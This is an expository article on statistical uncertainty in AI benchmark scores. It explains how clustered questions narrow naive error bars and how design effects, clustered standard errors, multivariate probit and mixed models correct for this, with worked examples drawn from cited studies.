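# Correlated Questions in AI Benchmarks: Multivariate Probit, Mixed Models and Overconfident Scores

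## Benchmark scores and the uncertainty that related questions add

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Many benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and report the percentage right. That percentage depends partly on luck, because an equally good set of different questions would have given a somewhat different score. Careful reports therefore include an error bar, which is usually calculated as if the questions were independent of one another.

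Benchmark questions are often not independent. A reading test may have sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage can get most of them wrong. A thousand such questions carry less information than a thousand unrelated ones, so an error bar that treats them as independent is too narrow. Survey statisticians faced the same problem when they interviewed several people in one neighbourhood, as did medical statisticians when they examined one patient several times. Their remedies range from a one-line correction to statistical models of correlated yes/no outcomes, chiefly the multivariate probit and the generalised linear mixed model.

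### The score and its naive standard error

Call each question or task an item, and score it 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not. With n items, the benchmark score p is the average of the n ones and zeros. Its standard error is the typical distance between an estimated score and the quantity it estimates. If the items are independent, the formula is

naive standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

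Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a single 0/1 score. It is largest when the model gets half the items right and zero when it gets all or none of them right. It is divided by n because good and bad luck cancel when many independent scores are averaged.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes the average of n independent scores more closely as n grows. The 95% describes the method, not any single interval. Over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value, and the share that actually do is the method's coverage. For a model that answers 70% of 1,000 items correctly, the naive standard error is 1.45 percentage points and the interval is 70% ± 2.8 points.

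Even when questions are unrelated, this simple interval can be unreliable for small samples with high success rates. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated these conditions and found that with fewer than 50 observations, the interval's coverage was often under 90%, and in some cases 60% or less. This problem hardly matters at 1,000 items and 70% correct.

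### Two targets, two error bars

A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the quantity it estimates, and a benchmark score could estimate either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the specific items in the benchmark. It is an expected score because language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Generalised accuracy is the model's expected score on the wider population of items that the benchmark represents.

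The two differ in what counts as luck. Write x for the model's chance of getting a given item right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, splits the variance of a score on n independent items into two parts:

variance of the score = [variance of x across items + average of x(1 − x)] / n

The first part of the uncertainty comes from differences in difficulty between items, since a new sample of items might be easier or harder. The second part comes from randomness in the answers. Both parts count as error when estimating generalised accuracy, but only the second counts when estimating benchmark accuracy, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same items.

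In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6. With 1,000 items and one answer to each, the 95% interval is about ±3.1 points for generalised accuracy and ±2.5 for benchmark accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the extreme case, where a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no sampling error, even though p(1 − p) is at its maximum.

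With one answer per item, the two parts always add up to p(1 − p). The naive standard error is therefore correct for generalised accuracy if the items are independent, but too large for benchmark accuracy. Estimating the two parts separately requires repeated runs.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, five times under each of two prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs under the longer prompt. The 95% interval was 4.1 points wide for its benchmark accuracy and 18.2 points wide for its generalised accuracy. An analyst who treated all 495 runs as independent would have got an interval 8.6 points wide, about twice the correct width for benchmark accuracy and less than half the correct width for generalised accuracy.

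Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks a report should target accuracy on the fixed set of questions only in special cases, such as a driving-theory test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Otherwise, Wang thinks, people care about the ability behind the score. Ye also accepts the fixed set for comparing two models on the same problems and for auditing a fixed bank of items. Wang's view seems closer to how people read scores, since few readers care about 99 particular LeetCode problems. But generalised accuracy treats the questions as a random sample, and benchmark builders rarely draw them at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems on LeetCode, and they concede that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation. An interval for generalised accuracy accounts for chance variation in which questions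 were drawn, but not for bias in how they were collected.

### Items that come in clusters

A cluster is a group of items that have something in common, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, or about sixteen per passage. MGSM has 2,500 items, made up of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. GSM-Symbolic has 50 variants of each of its templates, which are word problems whose names and numbers a program can change.

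DROP's 9,622 questions come from 588 passages rather than being picked one at a time from all possible questions. If a passage happens to suit a particular model, so do its questions, which means that luck in the selection averages out over 588 passages rather than 9,622 questions. This makes estimates of generalised accuracy less certain. Once the items are fixed, however, a hard passage is part of the benchmark, and the correlation it causes adds no sampling error as long as the model's answers to different items are separate random draws.

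In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect by having a small mathematics model answer GSM-Symbolic problems many times and assembling mock benchmarks from the results. Each mock benchmark had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty. The standard deviation of scores across benchmarks was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates.

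### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, measures how alike the items of a cluster are. It is the correlation between the model's scores on two items of the same cluster. Equivalently, it is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

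At ρ = 0 the clusters make no difference, and at ρ = 1 the model gets every item in a cluster right or every item wrong. If a model answers 70% of items correctly and ρ is 0.2, its chance of getting an item right is 76% when it got another item in the same cluster right, and 56% when it got that other item wrong. A link this modest is easy to miss when reading through a model's answers.

Its effect on the error bar follows from the variance of a sum. Let there be k clusters of m items each, so that n = km, and write v for p(1 − p), the variance of one item's score. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. One cluster contains m items with variance v, and m(m − 1) ordered pairs with covariance ρv. Hence

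variance of a cluster's total = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The clusters are independent of one another, so the variance of the grand total is k times this. The score is the grand total divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

variance of the score = (v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor v/n is the square of the naive standard error. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is the true variance of a score divided by its variance under independence. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Kalton, Brick and Lê credit the survey statistician Leslie Kish with coining the term in 1965. Kish arrived by intuition at a broader formula for surveys with unequal weights as well as clusters. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri later justified it with a statistical model in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (1999).

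If clusters differ in size, Anglin recommends replacing m with the average cluster size as a reasonable approximation, though it tends to be too low. When ρ is the same in every cluster, the exact replacement is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which gives large clusters more weight.

The design effect is a ratio of variances, so the standard error grows by a factor of its square root. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give as much information as the clustered ones.

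If the 1,000 items behind the earlier score of 70% form 100 clusters of ten with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the effective sample size is 1,000/2.8, or about 357. The standard error rises from 1.45 to 2.42 points, and the 95% interval widens from ±2.8 to ±4.8 points. Other values of ρ give the following results for the same benchmark.

| ICC (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
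|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 690 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 357 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | ±6.7 points |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | ±9.0 points |

Cluster size matters as much as ρ does. Even a correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of almost 3 in clusters of 100 items. Adding questions about the same passages raises the effective sample size only up to a limit, which is 100/0.2 = 500 for 100 passages with ρ = 0.2. Doubling the questions per passage from 10 to 20 would raise the effective sample size from 357 to 417, while doubling the number of passages would raise it to 714.

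The same arithmetic explains why the pooled interval for GPT-4.1 is narrower than the generalised-accuracy interval. The five runs on each problem form a cluster, and Zhou and colleagues estimate an ICC of 0.78 within it. The design effect is therefore about 4.1, and its square root predicts that the generalised-accuracy interval will be 2.0 times as wide as the pooled one. The measured ratio was 2.1.

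The simple formula is less accurate on Qiu's templates. With ρ at 0.74, it predicts that scores from ten variants of each of ten templates will have 2.8 times the standard deviation of scores from 100 separate templates, but the ratio measured on held-out data was 3.5. The measured ratio was higher because each baseline draw of 100 templates used a large part of the available pool, so the draws overlapped heavily and their scores varied less than the formula predicts. After Qiu corrected for this, the predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio was 3.52. The simple formula works when the pool of clusters is much larger than the sample drawn from it.

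### The clustered standard error

To use the design effect, an analyst needs a value for ρ. The clustered standard error needs none, and it works for clusters of any size. Write s for the score of an item, 0 or 1:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of [sum over the cluster's items of (s − p)]²)

The clustered formula subtracts the overall score from each item's score, adds up these differences within each cluster, and squares each cluster's sum. It then adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. The naive formula is nearly the same, but it squares each item's difference before adding anything up.

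The naive formula squares each question's difference from the overall score and then adds the squares, while the clustered formula adds the differences within each passage and then squares the sum. Suppose the overall score is 0.7 and a model gets all five questions on a passage wrong, so each difference is −0.7. The naive formula adds 5 × 0.49 = 2.45 to its total for this passage, while the clustered formula adds (−3.5)² = 12.25. On a passage with four right answers and one wrong one, the differences mostly cancel, and the clustered formula adds 0.25 where the naive one adds 0.85. If many passages have scores far from the overall score, the clustered standard error is larger.

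Miller writes the formula as the naive variance plus the products of the differences for every pair of items that share a cluster, and calls the result a "sliding scale". When the items within a cluster are uncorrelated, the products average out to zero and the formula gives the naive standard error. When the model gets each cluster entirely right or entirely wrong, each cluster acts as a single observation, and the formula reduces to the naive one with the number of clusters in place of n. For the 1,000 items above, these two extremes give the ±2.8 and ±9.0 points in the table.

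*Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models* (Liang and Zeger, 1986) gave this idea a general form in biostatistics. It addressed studies such as one recording the severity of children's respiratory disease every three months for a year and a half. Each child's successive visits are correlated, in an unknown pattern. Liang and Zeger proved that an analyst can fit the model as though the visits were independent, then estimate the variance from each child's deviations taken together. As the number of children grows, this estimate approaches the right value whatever the pattern within each child. It relies only on the children being independent of one another.

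In 2024, Miller proposed using clustered standard errors, which social scientists had developed for their own grouped data, in AI evaluations. On real benchmarks, Miller found that clustered standard errors were up to three times as large as naive ones. Miller also judged that the published intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension benchmarks were probably too narrow, and asked researchers to report the number of clusters beside the number of items. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, advises analysts to cluster on the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the benchmark's builders sampled, such as the passage. Fixed categories that were not sampled, such as the subjects of an exam, call for different treatment.

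Liang and Zeger's guarantee also holds only as the number of clusters grows. Qiu notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. DROP's 588 passages are plenty, but ten templates are too few. With a single cluster, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because the differences from the overall score add up to zero by construction.

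## The multivariate probit model

A clustered standard error allows for correlation within clusters but doesn't model it. An analyst can instead fit a model of how correlated right and wrong answers arise. One such model is the multivariate probit, which treats several yes/no outcomes as the results of unobserved, correlated normal variables. Ashford and Sowden proposed it in 1970 and applied it to respiratory symptoms in British coal miners.

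### Latent variables and thresholds

The multivariate probit model assumes that each item has a continuous quantity z behind it, which measures how well the AI model's attempt at that item went. The answer is correct if z is above zero and incorrect otherwise. Statisticians call z a latent variable because they observe only whether it is above zero.

In a probit model, z has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(μ), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below μ. A mean of 0 gives a success rate of 50%, a mean of 0.52 gives 70% and a mean of 1.28 gives 90%. As in any regression, μ can depend on known features of the items, such as their length or subject.

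The multivariate probit adds a correlation r between the latent variables of each pair of items. This latent correlation differs from the ICC, ρ, which concerns the 0/1 scores themselves. If a model misreads a passage, the latent variables of all the questions on it will tend to be low together, so r is positive. For J items, the probability of a particular set of scores y₁, …, y_J is an integral of the joint normal density:

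Pr(y₁, …, y_J) = ∫ over A₁ … ∫ over A_J of φ(z₁, …, z_J; μ, R) dz_J … dz₁

Here φ is the normal density with means μ and correlation matrix R. The range A_j is all values above zero if the model got item j right, and zero or below if it got item j wrong. The integral covers one quadrant of a plane when there are two items, and one of 1,024 regions of a ten-dimensional space when there are ten.

If the items are independent, the integral splits into a product of J simple probabilities. Otherwise it usually has no closed form. Chib and Greenberg (1996), in *Bayesian Analysis of Multivariate Probit Models*, give this difficulty as the main reason so few researchers had used the model.

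The variances are all set to 1 because they can't be estimated from any data. Only the sign of z affects the score, so multiplying z by a positive constant doesn't change it. For example, a latent variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 gives the same 69% success rate as one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Setting every variance to 1 picks one of these equivalent versions. We then only need to estimate the means and J(J − 1)/2 correlations, one for each pair of items.

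The correlations also constrain one another. If items A and B have a latent correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the latent correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. A fitting method has to satisfy such limits for all the items at once.

### From latent to observed correlation

Take two items that a model gets right 50% of the time each, with a latent correlation of 0.5. Both means are zero, so the model gets both items right when the point (z₁, z₂) falls in the upper-right quadrant. If the latent variables were uncorrelated, their joint density would be the same in every direction, and the quadrant would have a probability of 90/360, or 1/4. A change of coordinates turns the correlated pair into an uncorrelated one, but it also stretches the quadrant into a wedge of 90° + arcsin(r). The arcsine of 0.5 is 30°, so the wedge spans 120° and has a probability of 1/3. In radians,

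probability that both are correct = 1/4 + arcsin(0.5)/2π = 1/3

The correlation between the scores is the difference between the probability that both answers are correct and its value under independence, divided by the variance of one score: (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 1/3. Here, a latent correlation of 0.5 gives an observed correlation of about 0.33.

At a success rate of 90% there is no such shortcut, but numerical integration gives a probability of 0.832 that both answers are correct, against 0.81 under independence. The covariance is 0.0224 and the variance of one score is 0.09, so the observed correlation is only 0.0224/0.09, or 0.25. The table gives the results for other success rates, all with a latent correlation of 0.5, and the design effect for clusters of ten such items.

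| Success rate on each item | Both correct if independent | Both correct at r = 0.5 | Observed correlation | Design effect, clusters of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 0.490 | 0.557 | 0.32 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 0.810 | 0.832 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.12 | 2.1 |

The design-effect formula requires the correlation between scores. Using the latent correlation of 0.5 instead gives 5.5, which is too high in every row. Conversely, an ICC of 0.2 at a success rate of 70% corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.33.

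The table also shows why an ICC estimated for one model can be wrong for another. Even if the latent correlation between a passage's questions is the same for a weak model and a strong one, the strong model's scores will show a lower correlation.

A difference in difficulty also limits how strongly the scores on two items can correlate. If a model gets one item right 50% of the time and another 90% of the time, the correlation between the two scores cannot exceed 1/3, even if the latent correlation is 1, because the model will often pass the easy item and fail the hard one however closely they are related. A low observed correlation between a hard item and an easy one is therefore weak evidence that they are unrelated.

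The tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It is the latent correlation that reproduces an observed two-by-two table of right and wrong answers, given thresholds that match the two success rates. It is 0.5 for every row above. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) computes it for pairs of benchmark questions, with each language model contributing one pair of answers to the table. The correction assumes that the latent variables are jointly normal. A single two-by-two table cannot test this assumption, because every table with four nonzero cells has a tetrachoric correlation that reproduces it exactly.

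### Shared causes and direct effects

Two items can be correlated because something affects both, such as an unfamiliar topic. They can also be correlated because one answer affects the other, as when part (b) of a physics problem uses the number found in part (a). The following pair of equations covers both cases, with y_a as the 0/1 score on part (a):

part (a) is correct if μ_a + e_a > 0

part (b) is correct if μ_b + δy_a + e_b > 0

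The errors e_a and e_b are standard normal variables with correlation r. A shared cause makes r positive. A correct answer to part (a) raises the latent variable of part (b) by δ, the direct effect. Econometricians call this model recursive because the influence runs only from part (a) to part (b).

The ordinary multivariate probit has no δ, so its correlation absorbs both kinds of dependence. Economists have struggled to separate them in health insurance, where people with more cover also use more care. Expecting to be ill may lead people to do both (a shared cause), or having cover may lead them to use more care (a direct effect). *The Anatomy of Dependence in Multivariate Ordered Choice* (Komarova and Matcham, 2022) describes the single correlation from a standard model as a mixture of the two and "interpretable as neither". Its alternative model lets the threshold for one decision depend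 on the other. Using this model on US survey data, Komarova and Matcham attributed most of the link to the direct effect of cover. In data on how much money and time parents put into their children's education, the two kinds of dependence had opposite signs, and the standard model gave a moderate positive correlation.

Two answers can also influence each other, since a model that gives both in one reply might revise each to fit the other. Adding a term γy_b to the equation for part (a) can leave the statistical model without a definite prediction, although it seems the natural way to allow for this influence.

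When both means are zero and γ = δ = 1, each correct answer helps the other. If both errors are −0.5, two wrong answers satisfy the equations, but so do two right ones. When the means are still zero but γ = 1 and δ = −1, a correct (b) helps (a), while a correct (a) hurts (b). If the errors are −0.5 for (a) and 0.5 for (b), no pair of answers satisfies both equations. If (a) is wrong, then (b) is right, which makes (a) right. If (a) is right, then (b) is wrong, which makes (a) wrong.

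Heckman (1978), in *Dummy Endogenous Variables in a Simultaneous Equation System*, studied a general class of models of this type, in which latent normal variables lie behind discrete outcomes that enter one another's equations. Lewbel (2007), in *Coherency and Completeness of Structural Models Containing a Dummy Endogenous Variable*, calls such a model coherent and complete if every value of the errors and other inputs leads to exactly one outcome. For two yes/no outcomes, the standard condition is

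γ × δ = 0

At least one of the two effects has to be zero, so the model must be recursive. But *Novel Approaches to Coherency Conditions in LDV Models* (Hajivassiliou, 2008) shows how to keep both effects if their signs are known in advance, by excluding the combinations of errors for which the equations have no solution.

Another way around the problem is to specify the probability of each answer given the other, without latent variables. *Simultaneity in Binary Outcome Models with an Application to Employment for Couples* (Honoré, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses such a model, which Schmidt and Strauss proposed in 1975. The model is always coherent, but the effect of (a) on (b) must equal the effect of (b) on (a), so this shared effect measures association, much like a correlation. Among White American couples, for example, a wife was 18 percentage points more likely to work if her husband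 did, after allowing for age, education and children, but we can't tell from this figure who influenced whom.

### Why one table cannot separate the two

The scores on two items don't contain enough information to estimate even the recursive model. A two-by-two table of right and wrong answers has four proportions that add up to one, so only three are free, but the model has four unknowns: μ_a, μ_b, δ and r.

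In the worked example, the model gets each part right half the time and both right a third of the time. A latent correlation of 0.5 with no direct effect produces these rates. So does a latent correlation of zero with μ_b = −0.43 and δ = 0.86, because part (b) then has a success rate of 1/3 after a wrong (a) and 2/3 after a right one. More data would make the estimates of the three rates more precise but would not help distinguish between the two explanations.

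Méango and Mourifié (2013), in *A note on the identification in two equations probit model with dummy*, prove that for any value of r between −1 and 1, some choice of the other three unknowns matches the table exactly. In their numerical illustration, the true direct effect was 0.3, but values from −0.84 to 2.19 fitted equally well, so even the sign of the effect was undetermined.

A covariate gives a separate table for each of its values, and so more equations, but having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a single solution. Wilde argued in 2000 that one yes/no covariate affecting both outcomes would be enough, since it gives six free numbers for six unknowns. Méango and Mourifié point out that the equations are nonlinear and can have several solutions. In one of their examples, two separate values of r fit the data. In another, every value from about 0.48 to 0.60 fits almost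 perfectly. They prove that a two-valued variable is enough to determine r, and with it the direct effect, if it affects the first outcome and has no direct effect on the second.

Economists have to find a variable like that, but an AI evaluator can often create one. The evaluator can make the wording of part (a) easier in a random half of the runs, leave part (b) unchanged, and check whether the success rate on (b) changes. Alternatively, the evaluator can give the model the correct answer to (a). In the example above, the success rate on (b) should then stay at 1/2 if the correlation comes from a shared cause, and rise to 2/3 if it comes from a direct effect.

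An analyst who only needs an error bar on generalised accuracy can skip this experiment. The variance of a score depends on the correlations between items, whatever caused them, so both explanations of the same table imply the same design effect. Which explanation is correct matters for predicting what would happen if someone changed the test, for instance by splitting a two-part problem into separate questions.

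### Fitting the model

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the means and correlations that make the observed answers most probable. Each step of the search requires computing the normal integral for every observed set of answers. One could approximate the integral by drawing many sets of latent variables and counting how often they produce the observed pattern, but a pattern of ten answers may never occur in a thousand draws, which would make its estimated probability zero.

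The GHK simulator, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane, avoids this by building up the pattern one answer at a time. Cappellari and Jenkins (2003), in *Multivariate probit regression using simulated maximum likelihood*, describe the procedure, which goes as follows:

1. Compute the probability of the observed answer to the first item.
2. Draw a value for the first latent variable from the part of its distribution that fits this answer.
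3. Work out how that value shifts the distribution of the second latent variable, compute the probability of the observed second answer, and draw a value that fits it.
4. Continue to the last item and multiply the probabilities together.
5. Repeat with fresh draws and average the products.

For two correct answers in the 50% example, the first probability is 0.5. Suppose the draw for the first latent variable is 0.8. With a latent correlation of 0.5, the second latent variable has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so it is above zero with probability 0.68. The product of the two probabilities is 0.34, and the average over many draws approaches the exact 1/3. Every repetition gives a positive probability, and the average changes smoothly as the search adjusts the correlations.

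Too few repetitions can badly distort the estimated correlations. Cappellari and Jenkins tried the method on data from 95 households that showed whether the children went to private school and whether the head of the household had voted for a higher property tax. An exact calculation, which is feasible for two outcomes, gave a correlation of −0.27. The simulator gave −0.12 with five repetitions and −0.27 with a hundred.

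Computing time was the other constraint. A model with four outcomes and 5,000 observations took more than two hours on a desktop computer, and Cappellari and Jenkins warned that more than six or seven outcomes could take days or weeks. Computers have become much faster since 2003, but a single DROP passage has about sixteen questions. *Estimation of Multivariate Probit Models via Bivariate Probit* proposes fitting outcomes two at a time, which handles any number of them without simulation.

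Bayesian data augmentation avoids computing the integral by treating the latent variables as missing data and filling them in. Albert and Chib set out the idea in *Bayesian analysis of binary and polychotomous response data* (1993), and Chib and Greenberg extended it to the full multivariate probit. Starting from a guess at the means and correlations, the computer draws a latent value for every answer, above zero if the answer was correct and at or below zero if not. These values are ordinary continuous data, so drawing plausible new means is a routine regression problem.

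The correlations are harder because they must form a valid matrix. The computer proposes a small change to them and accepts or rejects it according to how well the new matrix fits the latent values and the prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believed beforehand. It always rejects an invalid matrix. The cycle then repeats with new latent values. In their larger examples, Chib and Greenberg ran 10,000 cycles after discarding the first 500, and used the spread of the draws to measure the uncertainty in each correlation.

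### One model, one row of answers

Both methods assume that the analyst has many independent sets of answers. Chib and Greenberg used data on 537 children examined at four ages and on the employment of 520 married women over seven years. Even the simplest case needs a lot of data. From the paired school and voting decisions of 95 residents of Troy, Michigan, they estimated one latent correlation at 0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.59.

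A single benchmark run provides far too little data to estimate every correlation in the full multivariate probit. GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions, so the probit has 198 × 197/2 = 19,503 correlations, one for each pair of questions. An AI model that answers each question once provides only one set of answers from which to estimate them.

No fitting method can overcome this. Suppose that every item has a success rate of 50%, and that each pair of items has a latent correlation of +1 if the model got both right or both wrong, and −1 otherwise. The observed answers then have a probability of 1/2, against 1/2¹⁹⁸ if the items were independent. No other matrix gives them a higher probability. The same construction works for any set of answers, so the best-fitting matrix just encodes the observed answers. A Bayesian analysis would still produce estimates,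 but they would mostly reflect the prior distribution.

Running the same model again on the same items does not help either, because the choice of passage, which causes the correlation, stays the same in every run. So if the model answers each item separately, its scores on two questions are uncorrelated across runs.

Testing many models provides real variation, since each model adds another set of answers to the same items, but it measures a somewhat different correlation. Strong models tend to get both questions in a pair right and weak models tend to get both wrong, even if the questions have nothing in common except that they measure overall ability. Truong and colleagues prove that if one ability explains all the results, no pair of items has a negative tetrachoric correlation across models. An analyst therefore has to remove the effect of overall ability before treating the correlations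 as evidence of clusters. It is also doubtful that models are independent observations, since so many share training data or were built from one another.

The alternative is to assume a pattern for the matrix in which a few numbers determine all the correlations. If the analyst knows the clusters, the simplest pattern is one correlation r for every pair inside a cluster and zero for every other pair. This is the same model as a probit with a random intercept for each cluster. It reduces the 19,503 unknowns to one and supplies the missing repetition. If the 198 items came in 66 clusters of three, the analyst would have 66 independent sets of three answers from which to estimate r. Similarly, when two models answer the same items, each item gives one pair of scores, and all the pairs can be used to estimate one correlation between the models.

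Chib and Greenberg's examples show both the benefit and the risk of assuming a single common correlation. In the data on whether children wheezed at four ages, the six separate correlations between ages had standard errors of 0.05 to 0.10. A single common correlation had a standard error of 0.025, and the data favoured this simpler model by a factor of more than 5,000. For the married women, the common correlation was 0.74, but the data overwhelmingly rejected it because employment in adjacent years was more closely related than employment several years apart. Variants of one mathematics template are probably more like the children's data, since no two variants are more closely related than any other two. Questions on a long passage may be more like the women's employment, because neighbouring questions may draw on the same paragraph.

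If the clusters are unknown, one option is a factor model, which explains the correlations by a few unobserved traits, such as algebra skill or knowledge of chemistry. Each item has a loading on each trait, which measures how strongly the item depends on it. With one trait, the latent correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so 198 loadings replace 19,503 correlations. Even 198 loadings are too many to estimate from one set of answers, so factor models need results from many AI models.

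The analyst can also let the correlation r depend on how similar two questions' texts are, so that it is high for similar questions and near zero for unrelated ones. A formula with two unknowns could do this, one for the correlation between near-identical questions and one for how quickly it falls as the texts diverge. One set of answers might then be enough to estimate both, because thousands of pairs of questions would inform the same two numbers. But the error bar would be reliable only if the model tends to get similarly worded questions right or wrong together.

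## Generalised linear mixed models

A probit with a single correlation for every pair of questions in a cluster is practical for one benchmark run. Generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs) make the same simplification by giving each cluster its own upward or downward shift in the chance of a correct answer. The analyst estimates how widely these shifts vary. GLMMs can also include shifts for individual questions and AI models, which makes them suitable for whole leaderboards.

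### From logistic regression to random effects

Logistic regression works with the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85 and 90% has 2.20. Log-odds can take any value, so adding effects together never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. With one known feature x, such as the length of the passage, the equation is

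log-odds of a correct answer = β + β₁x

Two items with the same features then have the same success rate, and their scores are independent. To allow for clusters, drop x for simplicity and add a shift u for each cluster c:

log-odds of a correct answer = β + u_c, where u_c is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

The shift u_c is called a random effect because the analyst treats it as a draw from a distribution. All items in the cluster share it. It is a random intercept because it moves the constant β. If β is 0 and σ is 1, about two-thirds of clusters have success rates between 27% and 73%.

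The random intercept summarises the differences between DROP's 588 passages in one variance, which also applies to new passages if the existing ones are a fair sample. An ordinary regression could estimate a separate constant for each passage, but these constants would not describe passages outside the benchmark, and the estimate for any passage with only right answers would be infinite.

When several AI models answer the same items, the equation can include a random effect for each source of variation. For AI model j and item i in cluster c,

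log-odds of a correct answer = β + θ_j + b_i + u_c + w_jc

| Term | What a large variance means |
|---|---|
| θ_j | AI models differ widely in overall ability |
| b_i | Items in the same cluster differ widely in difficulty, for all AI models alike |
| u_c | Some clusters are much harder than others, for all AI models alike |
| w_jc | AI models differ in which clusters they find hard |

The effects of AI models and items are crossed, because every AI model answers every item. Items are nested in clusters, because each item belongs to only one cluster. Leaving out a term can distort the results. An earlier draft of *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) left out the effect for individual items, which changed the standard errors of the differences between AI models.

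Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, fitted a crossed model to mathematics problems from 100 templates in 15 languages, with 20 problems per template and language. It has random effects for the template, the language, the AI model and each pairing of AI model and language. It has another for the AI model's family, so that a developer's many related versions do not count as independent observations. But it has no effect for each pairing of AI model and template. If an AI model fails all 20 problems from a template in one language, and other AI models find that template easy, the fitted model treats the failures as 20 independent chance events.

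Evaluations of AI agents add another source of variation, the scaffold, which is the software that gives a language model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) includes random effects for tasks, AI models and scaffolds, and for every pair of these. For example, the effect for an AI model and scaffold pair measures how much better or worse the model does with that scaffold than their separate effects predict.

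### How a shared shift creates correlation

Suppose an AI model has an 80% success rate on the easy half of a benchmark's passages and 40% on the hard half. Within a passage, its answers are independent. Its average success rate is 60%, so it gets two questions from different passages both right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. It gets two questions on the same passage both right 64% of the time if the passage is easy and 16% if it is hard, or 40% on average.

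The extra four percentage points are the covariance between the two scores. They are also the variance of the success rate across passages, since each rate is 0.2 away from the average and 0.2² = 0.04. This holds for any distribution of success rates, so

ρ = variance of the clusters' success rates / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the average success rate. Here ρ is 0.04/0.24, or 0.17. No answer influences any other. The correlation comes entirely from not knowing which kind of passage the questions belong to.

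### Latent and observed ICC

A mixed model reports σ² on the log-odds scale, not the variance of the success rates. To turn it into a correlation, write the model with a latent variable, as in the multivariate probit:

z = β + u_c + e, with a correct answer if z is above zero

For the log-odds equation, the error e has a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution but has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. In a probit, e has a variance of 1. The latent ICC is the share of the variance of z that lies between clusters:

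latent ICC = σ²/(σ² + π²/3) for the log-odds model

latent ICC = σ²/(σ² + 1) for the probit

With σ = 1 the first formula gives 0.23 and the second gives 0.5, so a value of σ means little without the scale.

The design effect depends instead on the correlation between the 0/1 scores. Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts (2015), in *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, give the conversion. Averaging the success rate over the distribution of u gives p, and averaging its square gives the probability that two items in a cluster are both correct. The observed ICC is then calculated as for the multivariate probit.

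For β = 0 and σ = 1, numerical integration gives a probability of 0.293 that both are correct, against 0.25 under independence. The observed ICC is therefore 0.043/0.25, or about 0.17. The table shows other values of σ on the log-odds scale, all at an average accuracy of 50%.

| σ | Latent ICC | Observed ICC | Design effect, clusters of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 2.6 |
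| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 4.5 |

The gap between the observed and latent ICC widens as average accuracy moves away from 50%. If σ is 1 and β is 2.20, the average accuracy is 87% and the observed ICC falls to 0.11, while the latent ICC is still 0.23.

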